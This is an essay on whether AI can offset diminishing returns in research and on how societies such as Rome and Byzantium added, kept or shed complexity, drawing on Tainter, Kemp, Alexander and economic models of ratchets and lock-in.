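In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the problem's size (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found the core of another refutation with no human input.

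Matrix multiplication shows more clearly how AI can interrupt diminishing returns. The schoolbook method of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and recent gains had shrunk to the third decimal place. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes OpenAI's proof in November that the exponent is exactly 2.25. This reduction was much larger than other recent ones, but the proof also rules out any lower exponent.

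The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to complete a calculation from his former field. He chose a problem whose difficulty lay in computation because it is hard to know in advance how difficult a new idea will be to find. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude completed the calculation about a month later. Working out the return on achievements like this would also require knowing what resources went into them, including computing, checking and failed attempts.

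Experimental science has changed less. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and put most of that time back into research. But Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. For 41 per cent, the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

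Scientists who saved time with AI also spent some of it checking the output. Codreanu told Hall that 89 per cent of them spent more than a tenth of the saved time this way, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI.

The contrast with mathematics arises largely because predictions in biology take more work to check. Mathematicians can test a proof against formal rules, often by computer. Biologists who predict what a protein does must make the protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system. James Zou, who builds AI tools for research at Stanford University, told Hall that existing automated laboratories can run only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry.

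Suppose half of a project's time goes on analysis and writing and half on experiments. If AI makes the analysis and writing ten times faster, the project takes 55 per cent as long as before. If AI makes them instantaneous, the project still takes 50 per cent as long. Experiments are then the bottleneck, so better AI for desk work saves little more time, and the best return comes from more laboratories. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models with the same result, in which the steps that are hardest to improve limit how far AI can speed up growth.

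Hermle, Jones and Althoff (2026), in Anthropic's report *AI for Scientific Discovery*, estimated how large the gains might be. They classified 207,049 research sessions with Claude and surveyed 528 researchers. The researchers mostly used Claude to analyse data and write, and seldom to generate ideas or collect data, the steps they considered most important. In the report's economic model, current AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science. If AI took over every step that isn't physical, output would rise up to 15- or 16-fold. These figures are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts.

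Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar concentration among 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. These tasks take a lot of time, but speeding them up does little for a field whose progress is limited by experiments.

More output may also bring less benefit than it appears to. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a finding that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as others and receive nearly five times as many citations. Yet AI adoption narrowed the range of topics that scientists studied by 4.6 per cent and reduced engagement between scientists by 22 per cent. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes using Claude to look for links between his calculations and other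 sciences. Many of the links were correct but unremarkable until experts in those fields steered the work.

Choosing what to pursue therefore takes resources too. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that even when reasoning is abundant, every simulation and model call uses money and energy, so scientists must decide which ideas to spend them on before anything reaches a laboratory.

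### Escape or postponement

AI would work like an energy subsidy if it made research much cheaper while ideas kept getting harder to find. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers what would happen if artificial researchers became as capable as human ones. People could then do more research by adding computing power, and the extra research might far outweigh the growing difficulty. Progress could be very fast, but each advance might still take more effort than the last, with money spent on computers and electricity instead of salaries.

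The estimate from Bloom and colleagues gives a rough idea of how long such a postponement could last. If research productivity halves every 13 years, effort has to double every 13 years to keep progress steady. If AI doubled research capacity, it would make up for 13 years of decline, and a sixteenfold increase (four doublings) would make up for 52. If people used the extra capacity to speed up progress instead, they would reach the harder problems sooner and the benefit would run out earlier.

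If returns kept declining at the same rate, research tools would have to double what researchers get from each unit of spending at least every 13 years, indefinitely, to offset the decline. Economists call a tool with such a lasting effect an "invention of a method of invention", and Codreanu and colleagues say AI would permanently speed up productivity growth if it turned out to be one.

A good test would track the full cost of successive advances of similar value for a decade or more, including computing, energy, checking, experiments and failed attempts. It would measure usable benefits, such as effective drugs, rather than numbers of papers. If the cost of each advance stopped rising in experimental fields as well as in mathematics, that would be strong evidence of an escape from diminishing returns. If it dropped once and then rose again, AI would only have postponed the problem. The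 results of autumn 2026 fit either outcome, because they cannot show what later advances will cost.

A postponement could be very valuable, but it carries the same risk as the energy subsidy in the example. Cheap AI could support far more research projects, data and specialities than people could maintain alone. If they later lost the AI, or decided to use much less of it, they would have to find another way to support all of that or give much of it up.

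## Collapse and deliberate simplification in history

A society that loses the resources that support its complexity has to find new ones or manage with less. According to the fifth premise, it will not choose to manage with less, so it collapses if it finds no new resources. Tainter compares three cases in which states at war ran short of money. The Western Roman Empire added complexity until it fell, the Byzantine Empire simplified, and the states of early modern Europe found new resources.

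### Rome, Byzantium and early modern Europe

Rome's conquests at first more than paid for themselves. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon, in what is now Turkey, doubled the state's budget in 130 BC, and Julius Caesar took so much gold from Gaul that its price fell by 36 per cent. The emperor Augustus (27 BC to AD 14) ended the policy of expansion, and after that the empire had to rely mainly on taxes from farming. It kept the rates fixed and rarely borrowed, so a war or a disaster could leave it short of coin.

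Emperors met such shortages by putting less silver into the denarius, the main silver coin. Nero began in AD 64 by cutting the silver from 98 to 93 per cent, when he had to pay for a war with Parthia and rebuild Rome after a fire. Tainter's 1988 book gives averages for whole reigns, from older measurements that put the silver content of Nero's coins slightly lower.

| Emperor | Reign (AD) | Average silver in the denarius |
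|---|---|---|
| Nero | 54–68 | 91.8% |
| Vespasian | 69–79 | 84.9% |
| Domitian | 81–96 | 90.8% |
| Trajan | 98–117 | 85.4% |
| Antoninus Pius | 138–161 | 80.0% |
| Marcus Aurelius | 161–180 | 76.2% |
| Commodus | 180–192 | 72.2% |
| Septimius Severus | 193–211 | 58.3% |

By the 260s a newer coin, the antoninianus, contained less than 5 per cent silver. Debasement also cancelled most of the rise in soldiers' pay. Septimius Severus paid a legionary 400 denarii a year, 78 per cent more than Augustus had. Even if the coins had weighed the same, the higher pay would have contained only about 6 per cent more silver, and Nero had also made the coin smaller.

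Between 235 and 284, civil wars, invasions and plague nearly destroyed the Roman empire. The emperors Diocletian and Constantine responded by enlarging the state. The army grew from about 300,000 soldiers before the crisis to 650,000 by the end of the fourth century, and Diocletian may have doubled the number of officials. To pay for them, the government taxed land whether or not anyone farmed it, and made villages cover the taxes of members who could not pay. In the 360s and 370s, between a third and a half of the arable land in some provinces lay abandoned. Some subjects no longer thought the empire worth defending. Balkan miners went over to the Visigoths in 378, and people in Gaul sometimes welcomed invaders as liberators. In 476, Germanic troops whom the government could no longer pay deposed the last emperor in Italy.

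The eastern half of the empire, which historians call the Byzantine Empire, survived the fifth century but faced a similar crisis in the seventh. Plague had killed a quarter to a third of its people in the 540s, and the Persians later conquered Syria, Palestine and Egypt. The emperor Heraclius halved pay in 616, debased the currency and eventually won the war. A few years later Arab armies took the same provinces, the richest in the empire, and kept them.

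Around 659 the government halved military pay again. It still could not pay its troops, even at a quarter of the old rate, so it gave them land in return for hereditary military service. Soldiers now supported themselves, and the state needed a much smaller apparatus for collecting and paying out money. It also merged provincial civil administration into the army.

Tainter argues that the soldiers fought better because they were defending their own farms. The empire held out against Arab raids that came nearly every year for two centuries. It almost doubled in size after 840, and by the early eleventh century its border was back on the Danube. But life had become much poorer. Cities across Anatolia had shrunk to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic.

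The states of early modern Europe neither collapsed nor simplified. Their arms race cost more than they could raise, and interest on war loans rose from 18 per cent in the 1520s to 49 per cent in the 1550s. Siena spent so much on modern fortifications against Florence that it had no money left for an army, and it lost its independence. Larger states kept going because they could draw on colonies and, later, fossil fuels. Tainter credits both ingenuity and luck, since these states could not have known they would find such resources.

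Luck mattered in Byzantium too. An Arab force besieged Constantinople for over a year from 717, and the city survived because the Byzantines ambushed the reinforcements. If the city had fallen, historians might now see the same reforms as stages in a collapse. Byzantium shows that simplification can work, but three cases are too few to show how often it does.

### Whether a forced simplification is a choice

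Byzantium is therefore a counterexample to the claim that complex societies can never simplify. Clay Shirky, who wrote about the internet and taught at New York University, did much to spread that claim. In *The Collapse of Complex Business Models* (2010), he used Tainter's work to explain why television companies could not cut their costs to suit the web. When societies fail to downsize, Shirky wrote, "it isn't because they don't want to, it's because they can't." He presented this as Tainter's own answer. Within about a week, the economics blog EconLog (2010) had reprinted the passage and applied it to the US government.

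In his book, Tainter says only that societies rarely drop complex features. His starker 1996 statement is closer to Shirky's version, but he later accepted that societies can simplify. Shirky also traces complexity to a surplus that people need to manage, a view Tainter calls naive.

Shirky's best example comes from the telephone company AT&T. In the mid-1990s its staff asked him how anyone could provide good web hosting for $20 a month. He told them that nobody did, because the hosting the industry sold wasn't very good. AT&T had prized reliability for a century and was unwilling to compete on those terms. Tom Slee (2010), in *Wikibollocks*, objected that Shirky's stories are about expensive production, not complexity. The objection is sound, but the example also shows that an industry can simplify when one of its firms cannot, since customers got simple, cheap hosting from other companies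 while AT&T stayed as it was.

It is less clear whether the Byzantines chose to simplify. Tainter thinks their emperors could hardly have taxed a shrunken population more heavily. He concludes more generally that people give up established institutions only when they can no longer keep them going.

The loss of the provinces forced the emperors to spend less, but they chose how to do it. They gave soldiers land and merged two administrations into one, when they could have left the army unpaid and risked a mutiny like the one that ended the Western Empire. They did not choose the decay of cities and schools, which by Tainter's own definition looks more like a partial collapse. Byzantium shows that a state can simplify and survive when it has run out of money, but not that a state will simplify while it can still afford not to.

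Rome provides a few smaller examples of cutting back in better times. The emperor Hadrian gave up his predecessor Trajan's conquests in Mesopotamia and Assyria. Hadrian's successor, Antoninus Pius, tried to reduce the number of officials and sold some imperial estates. He left a surplus of 675 million denarii, about five times Rome's yearly income under Augustus, though the coins contained less silver than they had in Augustus's time.

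Neither Hadrian nor Antoninus simplified Roman society as a whole. Tainter calls Trajan's conquests financially untenable, so Hadrian was under some pressure to abandon them, and he spent heavily on buildings and handouts. Antoninus economised without being forced to by the loss of a province. The surplus he built up was the kind of reserve that Tainter says a society needs against rare shocks. It helped for a while, but the next emperor, Marcus Aurelius, used it up on wars with Germanic peoples while plague was killing his taxpayers.

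### Extraction as the source of weakness

Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives another reason why states fail to cut back. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025) he calls large states "Goliaths", meaning collections of hierarchies that those at the top maintain by violence. He set out the argument in a 2025 interview on The Great Simplification.

Kemp argues that wealth and power accumulate at the top because people can use each to gain more of the other. Elites take a growing share from their subjects, their neighbours and the land. Conquest is easy at first, but later campaigns take armies further from home and bring in less. Mines and fields yield less as people work them harder. A growing elite also competes for a limited number of high offices, and the losers may start civil wars. Kemp calls this process "diminishing returns on extraction". It leaves a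 state so fragile that a drought, an epidemic or an invasion can bring it down.

Tainter leaves open why nobody scraps the least useful parts of a complex society when returns on complexity have fallen so far. Kemp's answer is oligarchy. The people who could order the cuts are often those who would lose most from them, and their wealth protects them longest from the consequences of doing nothing. A state can therefore keep up a structure that most of its members would be glad to lose.

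Much of Tainter's Roman evidence fits Kemp's theory equally well. By AD 400 about 20 senatorial families owned most of Gaul and Italy. When powerful landowners had their land assessed too low, officials divided the missing tax among everyone else. Peasants who fled their farms were escaping taxes, and it made little difference to them whether the burden came from having too many officials or from the privileges of large landowners.

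Kemp's wider evidence is suggestive but less conclusive. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, describes his example of Çatalhöyük, a settlement in Turkey founded about 9,000 years ago. For about a thousand years its houses were similar in size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then the houses began to differ. Economists estimate that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, doubled within three centuries. The inhabitants were gone a few centuries later.

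But Kemp also says that inequality rises over time in most hierarchies. If so, it will usually be high before a collapse whether or not it is the cause. He told Hagens about a study of 48 past societies in which inequality averaged about three-quarters of the theoretical maximum, the level at which one person would hold all the surplus. Rome was at about the same level. If most societies were that unequal, inequality alone cannot explain why some fell and others did not. A better test would compare states that had similar levels of inequality and faced similar shocks.

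Kemp cites the archaeologist Peter Peregrine, who studied how past societies coped with sharp changes of climate and found that those with more inclusive government changed less under the strain. This supports Kemp's view that oligarchies respond badly to danger, though inclusive societies may have had other advantages.

The two theories recommend different reforms. If complexity is the problem, a government should cut offices and rules regardless of who benefits from them. It should instead spread wealth and power more widely if the problem is extraction, even when that requires new courts or assemblies that make the society more complex. The Byzantine case doesn't show which theory is right, because its rulers shrank the administration and gave land to soldiers at the same time.

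### Who gained when states fell

Kemp adds that collapse often left ordinary people better off. He relies largely on skeletons, since taller people with sound teeth and bones have usually eaten well. According to Wismayer, by the end of the Western Empire, people under Roman rule were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued. After the empire fell, people were taller and had fewer cavities. Kemp thinks this is partly because Rome had encouraged grain farming, which was easy to tax, and people later ate more meat and other animal protein.

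Hagens pointed out that these figures describe only the people who survived, and Kemp agreed that this explains part of the gain. When a population shrinks, workers become scarce and can demand higher wages, as they did after the Black Death. The skeletons therefore show that later generations were healthier, but not that collapse was good for the people alive when it began, many of whom may have died early because of it.

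The effects of the end of Roman rule also depended on where people lived. Someone in parts of Britain could have grown up in a prosperous market town with Roman baths, soldiers and coins, and seen all of them disappear within a lifetime. A peasant in Spain might have noticed no change except that the tax collector spoke a different language.

Kemp's modern example is Somalia, whose government fell in 1991. He told Wismayer that over the next decade maternal mortality dropped by 30 per cent and extreme poverty by 20 per cent. Crediting the absence of a state would require comparing those figures with changes in neighbouring countries. Kemp does not expect a global collapse to be so mild. He compares modern society to a ladder whose rungs have gone, so people fall further the higher they climb.

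### Peoples who got rid of their rulers

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that people have often tried out hierarchies and then deliberately abandoned them. If they are right, Tainter may have missed some complex societies that simplified and survived, because he looked mainly at empires.

Teotihuacan, an ancient city near what is now Mexico City, may be one of them. Around AD 200, a rising class of priests built the Feathered Serpent Pyramid there and carried out human sacrifices. Later, people destroyed the temple and put the city's wealth into rebuilding. On The Great Simplification, Kemp said that archaeologists find surprisingly equal housing and no signs of rulers after this apparent revolt. The old oligarchy eventually returned, and the city burned during either a conflict within the elite or a popular rebellion.

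No written account of the revolt exists, so archaeologists infer it from the buildings. Even if they are right, it is doubtful whether Teotihuacan became simpler in Tainter's sense. It lost a layer of hierarchy, but rebuilding a city takes a lot of organisation. The cities of the Indus Valley, some with up to 40,000 people, also seem to have managed without central rulers. Hierarchy is only one part of complexity, and these cities suggest that people can do without it and keep much of the rest.

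People who disliked their rulers could also leave, as the Chacoans did. Kemp thinks this option influenced where states arose. He observes that early states tended to form on what he calls "caged land", such as the Nile valley, where desert or sea made it hard to get away. Population growth also made leaving harder, because there was less free land to move to. Examples of people walking away from a state therefore come disproportionately from places and periods where walking away was easy. They are weak evidence about a country whose neighbours have occupied all the land around it.

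### A statistical test of overload

Researchers have since put Tainter's theory into equations, as in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018), but a model cannot show that past societies behaved as it predicts. Joseph Zeller's preprint *Threshold Instability in Large-Scale Human Systems* (2026) looks for a similar pattern in the Seshat databank.

Zeller calculated the ratio of growth in a society's institutions to growth in its population and territory, which stand in for its energy supply. The measure of institutions combines levels of hierarchy, government offices, public works, record-keeping and money. A high ratio means institutions outgrew the resources supporting them. Zeller estimated that the risk of collapse within the next hundred years reached 50 per cent at a ratio of 2.12.

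Zeller measured how well the model separates societies that collapsed from those that did not by calculating its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen society that collapsed than to a randomly chosen one that survived. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The main model scored 0.72 in cross-validation, where it was tested on cases left out of the fitting. A second model, which used only the level of institutional complexity, scored 0.64.

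Both scores are only modestly better than chance, and the higher one is based on just 21 observations. Another table in the preprint's supplement gives 0.63 for the same 21 cases. When Zeller tried to predict collapse within 50 years, the score was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The threshold is also weakly supported. It lies at the 95.24th percentile, which is 20 divided by 21, so only one observation lies above it. According to the supplement, a society can also pass the threshold and survive.

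The main model leaves out periods when the combined measure of population and territory was not growing. It would therefore exclude Byzantium after the Arab conquests and any other society coping with a sudden loss of resources. Zeller also counts the end of a regime as a collapse, whereas Tainter requires a substantial loss of complexity. Because hierarchy is part of the measure of institutions, the results cannot show whether Tainter or Kemp has the better explanation. At most, the preprint offers weak evidence that societies are more likely to collapse when their institutions outgrow their resources, and it does not test whether they could have cut back.

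### Simplifying before a crisis

Some people challenge the fifth premise by arguing that industrial societies should simplify before they have to. In *Resilience through simplification*, Samuel Alexander (2012) accepts that solving problems usually adds complexity and that the returns diminish. He concludes that a society should start reducing complexity once the burdens of adding more outweigh the benefits.

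Tainter rejects this strategy because he thinks problems are inevitable and take energy to solve, and because he doubts people would agree to it. In a passage Alexander quotes, Tainter writes that "humans will not ordinarily forgo affordable consumption of things they desire" because of abstract projections about the future. He grants that Byzantium simplified and thrived, but notes that the change was forced and temporary. He says the case "offers no hope that this can be commonly done".

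Alexander replies to the first reason by asking what counts as a problem. A state that fears its neighbour may see a need for a bigger army, while another in the same position may see an opportunity for trade. Even when people agree on the problem, some solutions may take far less energy than others. People may also disagree about whose problems deserve attention. Alexander concludes that a society can eliminate some problems by changing what it values, and spend the energy it saves on those that remain.

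Tainter's argument has a gap because he tends to treat problems as if they arrived from outside. People can remove some problems by deciding that they do not need something, such as a new car every few years, but this does not work for necessities like clean water. Alexander acknowledges that some problems will remain however people think about them.

In response to the second reason, Alexander cites research suggesting that many people in rich countries would be happier if they consumed less and had more free time. If that is true, simplifying would not be a sacrifice. But people can consume less without reducing complexity. A couple who both move to a three-day week may spend less, while their employers hire more people to cover the work and need more rules for handing it over. Alexander says only that lower consumption would *generally* mean less complexity, and he offers no measurements.

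Tainter and Alexander also disagree about what to preserve. Alexander (2014) explains in *Voluntary simplification as an alternative to collapse* that Tainter uses "sustainability" to mean keeping the present civilisation going, whereas Alexander uses it to mean changing that civilisation until it can live within the planet's limits. A smaller economy with fewer specialists could therefore fail Tainter's standard but meet Alexander's.

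Tainter and Alexander are closer on the practical question than they appear. Tainter predicts that people will not ordinarily choose to consume less, but his objection leaves open that they could. Alexander expects no government to begin the process, because governments depend on taxes from a growing economy. He puts his hopes in households and local movements, such as ecovillages and "transition towns", where residents organise to use less fossil fuel. He admits that these movements are still marginal.

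Local movements can reduce what their members consume, but they have little influence over some of the largest costs of complexity. Alexander's main example of wasted effort is military spending, which a country cannot safely cut while its rivals keep arming.

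## What makes a step in complexity hard to reverse

The fourth premise is that additions to complexity become hard to reverse, whatever the obstacle. Some obstacles depend on rivals, so a country might cut its army if its rivals cut theirs. Others, such as forgotten skills, would remain even if every rival disappeared. Tainter's evidence that societies rarely drop such additions does not establish whether they could, so testing the premise requires identifying what prevents people from going back when they would prefer to.

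### What counts as a ratchet

Let *F* be the money, time and disruption needed to take a step, and *B* the money, time and disruption needed to undo it. A process is a ratchet if people can take such steps repeatedly and *B* is much larger than *F* each time. *B* doesn't include the benefits people give up by going back, so a town that keeps its hospital because the residents value it is not caught in a ratchet, however long the hospital stays open. To tell the difference, one can ask whether people would go back if *B* were zero.

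Several other ideas are easy to confuse with a ratchet. Real cases often fit more than one of them, so the examples here are simple.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | Each step is easy to take and much harder to undo | A cable tie tightens with a light pull, but loosening it takes a tool |
| Momentum | A change continues for a while after its cause has stopped | A young population keeps growing for decades after births fall to replacement level |
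| Path dependence | The outcome depends on early events, which may be accidents | Friends still meet at the first of two equally good cafés they tried, though moving would cost nothing |
| Lock-in | An option persists because switching costs more than it gains | A customer stays with an expensive phone company because the exit fee is larger than the saving |
| Hysteresis | A change and its reversal happen under different conditions | A thermostat turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 |
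| Strict irreversibility | No amount of effort can undo the change | The dodo became extinct |

The fourth premise requires only a ratchet, meaning a step that people can still reverse if they accept the burden. In *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025) use "ratchet" more broadly, for any irreversibility in how a technology develops in a society, including cases where people merely believe that dismantling it would be too great a burden. Better information can correct such a belief if it is mistaken, but a missing workforce needs a different remedy.

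A ratchet can also work by lowering the cost of the next step forward. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) is a mathematical study of how health services take up AI. In its model, the cost *c* of full AI adoption falls at a rate of δ*c* whenever adoption is above a certain threshold, and otherwise stays the same. If δ is 0.2 a year, a trial that stays above the threshold for one year lowers the cost by 18 per cent, and a second year brings the total to 33 per cent. Such a trial makes the next attempt easier even if it fails. But this ratchet is an assumption built into the equation, which has no term for staff who leave or forget what they learned.

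### When going back stops paying

Suppose a country replaces its system for keeping public records, and the new system is worse by 2 a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, losing 2 a year for ever is equivalent to losing 40 now, because 40 invested at 5 per cent pays 2 a year. Returning to the old system costs 10 at first, and the cost rises by 8 a year as staff forget the old methods and offices scrap the equipment.

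| Years since the change | Cost of going back | Value of going back | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 1 | 18 | 40 | 22 |
| 2 | 26 | 40 | 14 |
| 3 | 34 | 40 | 6 |
| 3.75 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| 10 | 90 | 40 | −50 |

The step becomes hard to reverse because the cost of going back keeps rising. After 3.75 years that cost passes 40, and going back is no longer worthwhile, even though the old system was better all along. If officials take three years to establish that the new system is worse, they have nine months left to act.

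The deadline depends heavily on how much people care about the future. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the present value of the loss is 100, and going back remains worthwhile for more than 11 years. At 10 per cent, it is 20, and the country is locked in after 15 months. The deadline also depends on the cost continuing to rise. If the cost levelled off at 35, going back would always be worthwhile. So evidence that a reversal becomes more expensive in the first few years does not show that it will eventually become too expensive.

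The example also produces hysteresis. After ten years, going back costs 90, so it is worthwhile only if the new system is worse by more than 4.5 a year. A much smaller disadvantage would have stopped the country from adopting the system.

The economist Avinash Dixit found a similar gap in 1989, in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*. Suppose a firm pays 4 to enter a market, spends 1 a year to make one unit of its product, and can leave at no cost. The interest rate is 2.5 per cent. If the firm knew that a change in the price would last, it would enter above 1.10, which covers its running cost and the interest on its entry cost, and leave below 1.00. If the price instead drifts unpredictably by about 10 per cent a year, the firm enters at about 1.47 and leaves at about 0.77, according to Dixit's equations. A firm that entered at 1.47 will stay when the price returns to 1.00, because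 if it left and the price recovered, it would have to pay the entry cost again.

Dixit's firms are slow to enter a market as well as to leave it, since they wait for a much higher price before they enter. His result can explain why a society is slow to drop an institution, but it also implies that the society would be slow to adopt one. If societies add institutions quickly and drop them slowly, the people who add them are probably ignoring how hard they are to reverse or expecting the burden to fall on someone else.

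Uncertainty does not always make people slow to leave, either. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm with a research project whose results it cannot predict. The firm tends to abandon the project quickly as profitability falls, sometimes while it could still expect to make money.

### Population, skills and the loss of alternatives

Girard and colleagues sort the obstacles to using less digital technology into social, technological and political ratchets. These groups also fit other kinds of complexity, although obstacles in the same group can need quite different remedies.

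One social obstacle is a population that has grown to depend on the system. Suppose a valley feeds 10,000 people, and new canals double the harvest. A few generations later 20,000 people live there, each eating about as much as their ancestors did. If they abandoned the canals, half of them would have no food. Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021) describe this as part of Tainter's theory in *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience*. They写 that a larger population or a higher standard of living uses up the benefit of added complexity, while the extra demand for energy remains. To give up the canals safely, the valley would need another source of food, or several generations of emigration or low birth rates.

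Demand can grow in the same way without population growth, and such demand is usually easier to reduce. But people make commitments that depend on what they consume. A family that bought a house far from work because a fast road made the commute easy would have to move or find another job to give up driving.

People may also lose the skills that the old system required. *Evaluating Hidden Costs of Technological Change* (Martin, 2019) explains this in terms of *scaffolds*, arrangements such as apprenticeships that help people acquire an ability. A technology can displace a scaffold by doing a task that people used to learn through it. As the technology spreads, the activities that taught the skill change or stop. Newcomers then find the task difficult or impossible without the technology, so it becomes more necessary than it was when people adopted it.

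Farmers who replaced their horses with tractors, for example, stopped supporting horse breeders, harness makers and the older workers who taught boys to plough. A return to horses could go no faster than horses breed and people learn. In the record system example, the difficulty of going back rises steadily. Here it may stay fairly low while retired ploughmen can still teach, then jump when the last of them dies, because people would have to rebuild the skill from books and by trial and error.

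Even people who keep the skill may have nowhere to use it. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich called this a *radical monopoly*, in which people can meet a need only through a type of industrial product, not just a single brand of it. Illich's example was the car, which had shaped Los Angeles so thoroughly that people could hardly get about on foot or by bicycle. Residents could still walk, but their jobs and shops were too far away. One person giving up a car there would not shorten the distances. For people to walk again, the city would have to put homes, shops and workplaces closer together, which it can only do for many people at once.

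Girard and colleagues call digital technology a "hyper-radical monopoly" because they argue that people in Western societies can hardly deal with the state or take part in social life without it. This is too sweeping, since the monopoly is stronger in some services than in others. A tax office that still accepts paper forms, for example, leaves people an alternative. Where an office has removed that alternative by closing its counters, reopening them would require staff and premises, but taxpayers would have little to relearn.

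### Parts that depend on other parts, and users on other users

Technological obstacles arise because later additions depend on earlier ones. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt calls this *generative entrenchment*. The more parts depend on an element, the more damage changing it is likely to do, so it tends to stay as it is. Wimsatt first applied the idea to living things, where a change early in an embryo's development can disrupt everything that follows.

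Wimsatt (2019), in *Articulating Babel*, extends this idea to culture, and above all to skills. People have to master some skills before they can learn others, and mathematics and the sciences that use it depend on long sequences of such skills. A university can rewrite a final-year course without affecting much else, but if schools changed how they taught arithmetic, teachers of algebra, physics and accounting would all have to adjust.

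The risk of changing an element grows quickly with the number of parts that depend on it. If each part has a 90 per cent chance of still working after the change, independently of the others, ten parts will all still work only about 35 per cent of the time, and fifty parts about 0.5 per cent of the time.

On this account, the newest additions should be the easiest to remove, because little depends on them yet. In Arthur's jet engine example, designers could drop the sensors on the bleed valves if they no longer needed the valves, but could not drop the compressor without redesigning the whole engine. Entrenchment can therefore explain why old elements last, but not why a government keeps last year's regulation. To remove an entrenched element, people must either replace whatever depends on it, starting with the newest parts, or find a substitute that does the same job.

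The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point about scale in *Entrenchit Happens*. People often replace small systems, but they rarely replace interlocking practices that the whole world shares, such as languages and legal systems. He suggests that familiar styles of software could dominate for a long time for the same reason. Hanson is observing how often such practices change, and some may have lasted because they work well rather than because they are hard to replace.

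A technology can also be hard to leave because other people use it. Suppose 101 people use messaging system A. Each gets a benefit of 10 from it, plus 0.1 for every other user, which makes 20. System B offers 15, plus 0.1 for every other user. A person who switches alone gets only 15, so nobody moves, although everyone would get 25 if they all moved together. Once 26 people have switched, each of the others gains by following. People can therefore escape this kind of lock-in if about a quarter of them agree to move at the same time, or if someone links the two systems so that those who switch can still message everyone.

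Economists call such benefits *network effects*. Arthur showed that when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, a small early lead, perhaps due to chance, can decide which technology takes the whole market. *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* (2021) describes a model in which people settle on either the better or the worse of two technologies. The worse one can persist when the influence of other users outweighs the difference in quality. But both outcomes are only *metastable*, which means that enough random changes of mind can tip the whole group from one to the other. Lock-in in this sense is therefore temporary, and researchers can use the model to calculate how long it lasts.

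The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it survived because typists learned the layout that offices used, and offices bought the machines that typists knew. He thought the Dvorak layout, which dates from the 1930s, was faster. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this, pointing out flaws in the trials that favoured Dvorak and citing a 1956 US government test that found no advantage in retraining typists. If they are right, QWERTY is evidence that an early choice can last, but not that people were worse off because of it.

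Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three kinds of path dependence. An early choice may do no harm, people may regret it only with hindsight, or they may have known it was worse and been able to avoid it. The record-keeping system in the example is the second kind. The country learned that the system was worse only by using it, so it would have benefited from finding out sooner, but not from better judgement at the start.

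Besides network effects, *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) describes another source of increasing returns, *learning by doing*, in which a technology becomes cheaper as producers gain experience with it. A rival technology may then look expensive only because few people have made it, and a government could buy it until its cost came down. That might still not be enough to change a whole energy system. *Policy with stochastic hysteresis* (2021) cites a review by Roger Fouquet, who found strong and lasting path dependence in energy systems. He traced it to institutions and behaviour as well as technology and infrastructure, and a cheaper product does not by itself change institutions or behaviour.

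### People who gain, and states that compete

The main domestic political obstacle is that some people gain from the present arrangement. Suppose a programme costs a million taxpayers 1 each a year and gives 500 people benefits worth 1,500 each. Ending it would save the taxpayers 1,000,000 and cost the recipients 750,000, for a net gain of 250,000. But each taxpayer would save only 1 while each recipient would lose 1,500, so the recipients have far more reason to campaign. The taxpayers could compensate them in full and still gain. But the recipients would have to trust future governments to keep paying, so they may prefer to keep the programme.

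Girard and colleagues give two explanations of why politics makes complexity hard to reverse, and the two do not fit well together. The first, which they take from Tainter, is that leaders are afraid to withdraw comforts because the public would stop seeing their rule as legitimate and might overthrow them. The second is that complexity concentrates power so much that most people have no influence. A leader who wants to simplify has to persuade the public if the first explanation is right. But if most people have no influence, the public may already be willing to simplify, and the power to decide would have to change hands.

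Competition with other states makes it hard for a country to reduce its complexity. Tainter borrows the term *peer polities* from the archaeologist Colin Renfrew for neighbouring states of roughly equal strength, such as the Greek city-states or the kingdoms of medieval Europe. Each copies the others' advances in weapons and organisation, so spending rises but no state becomes safer for long.

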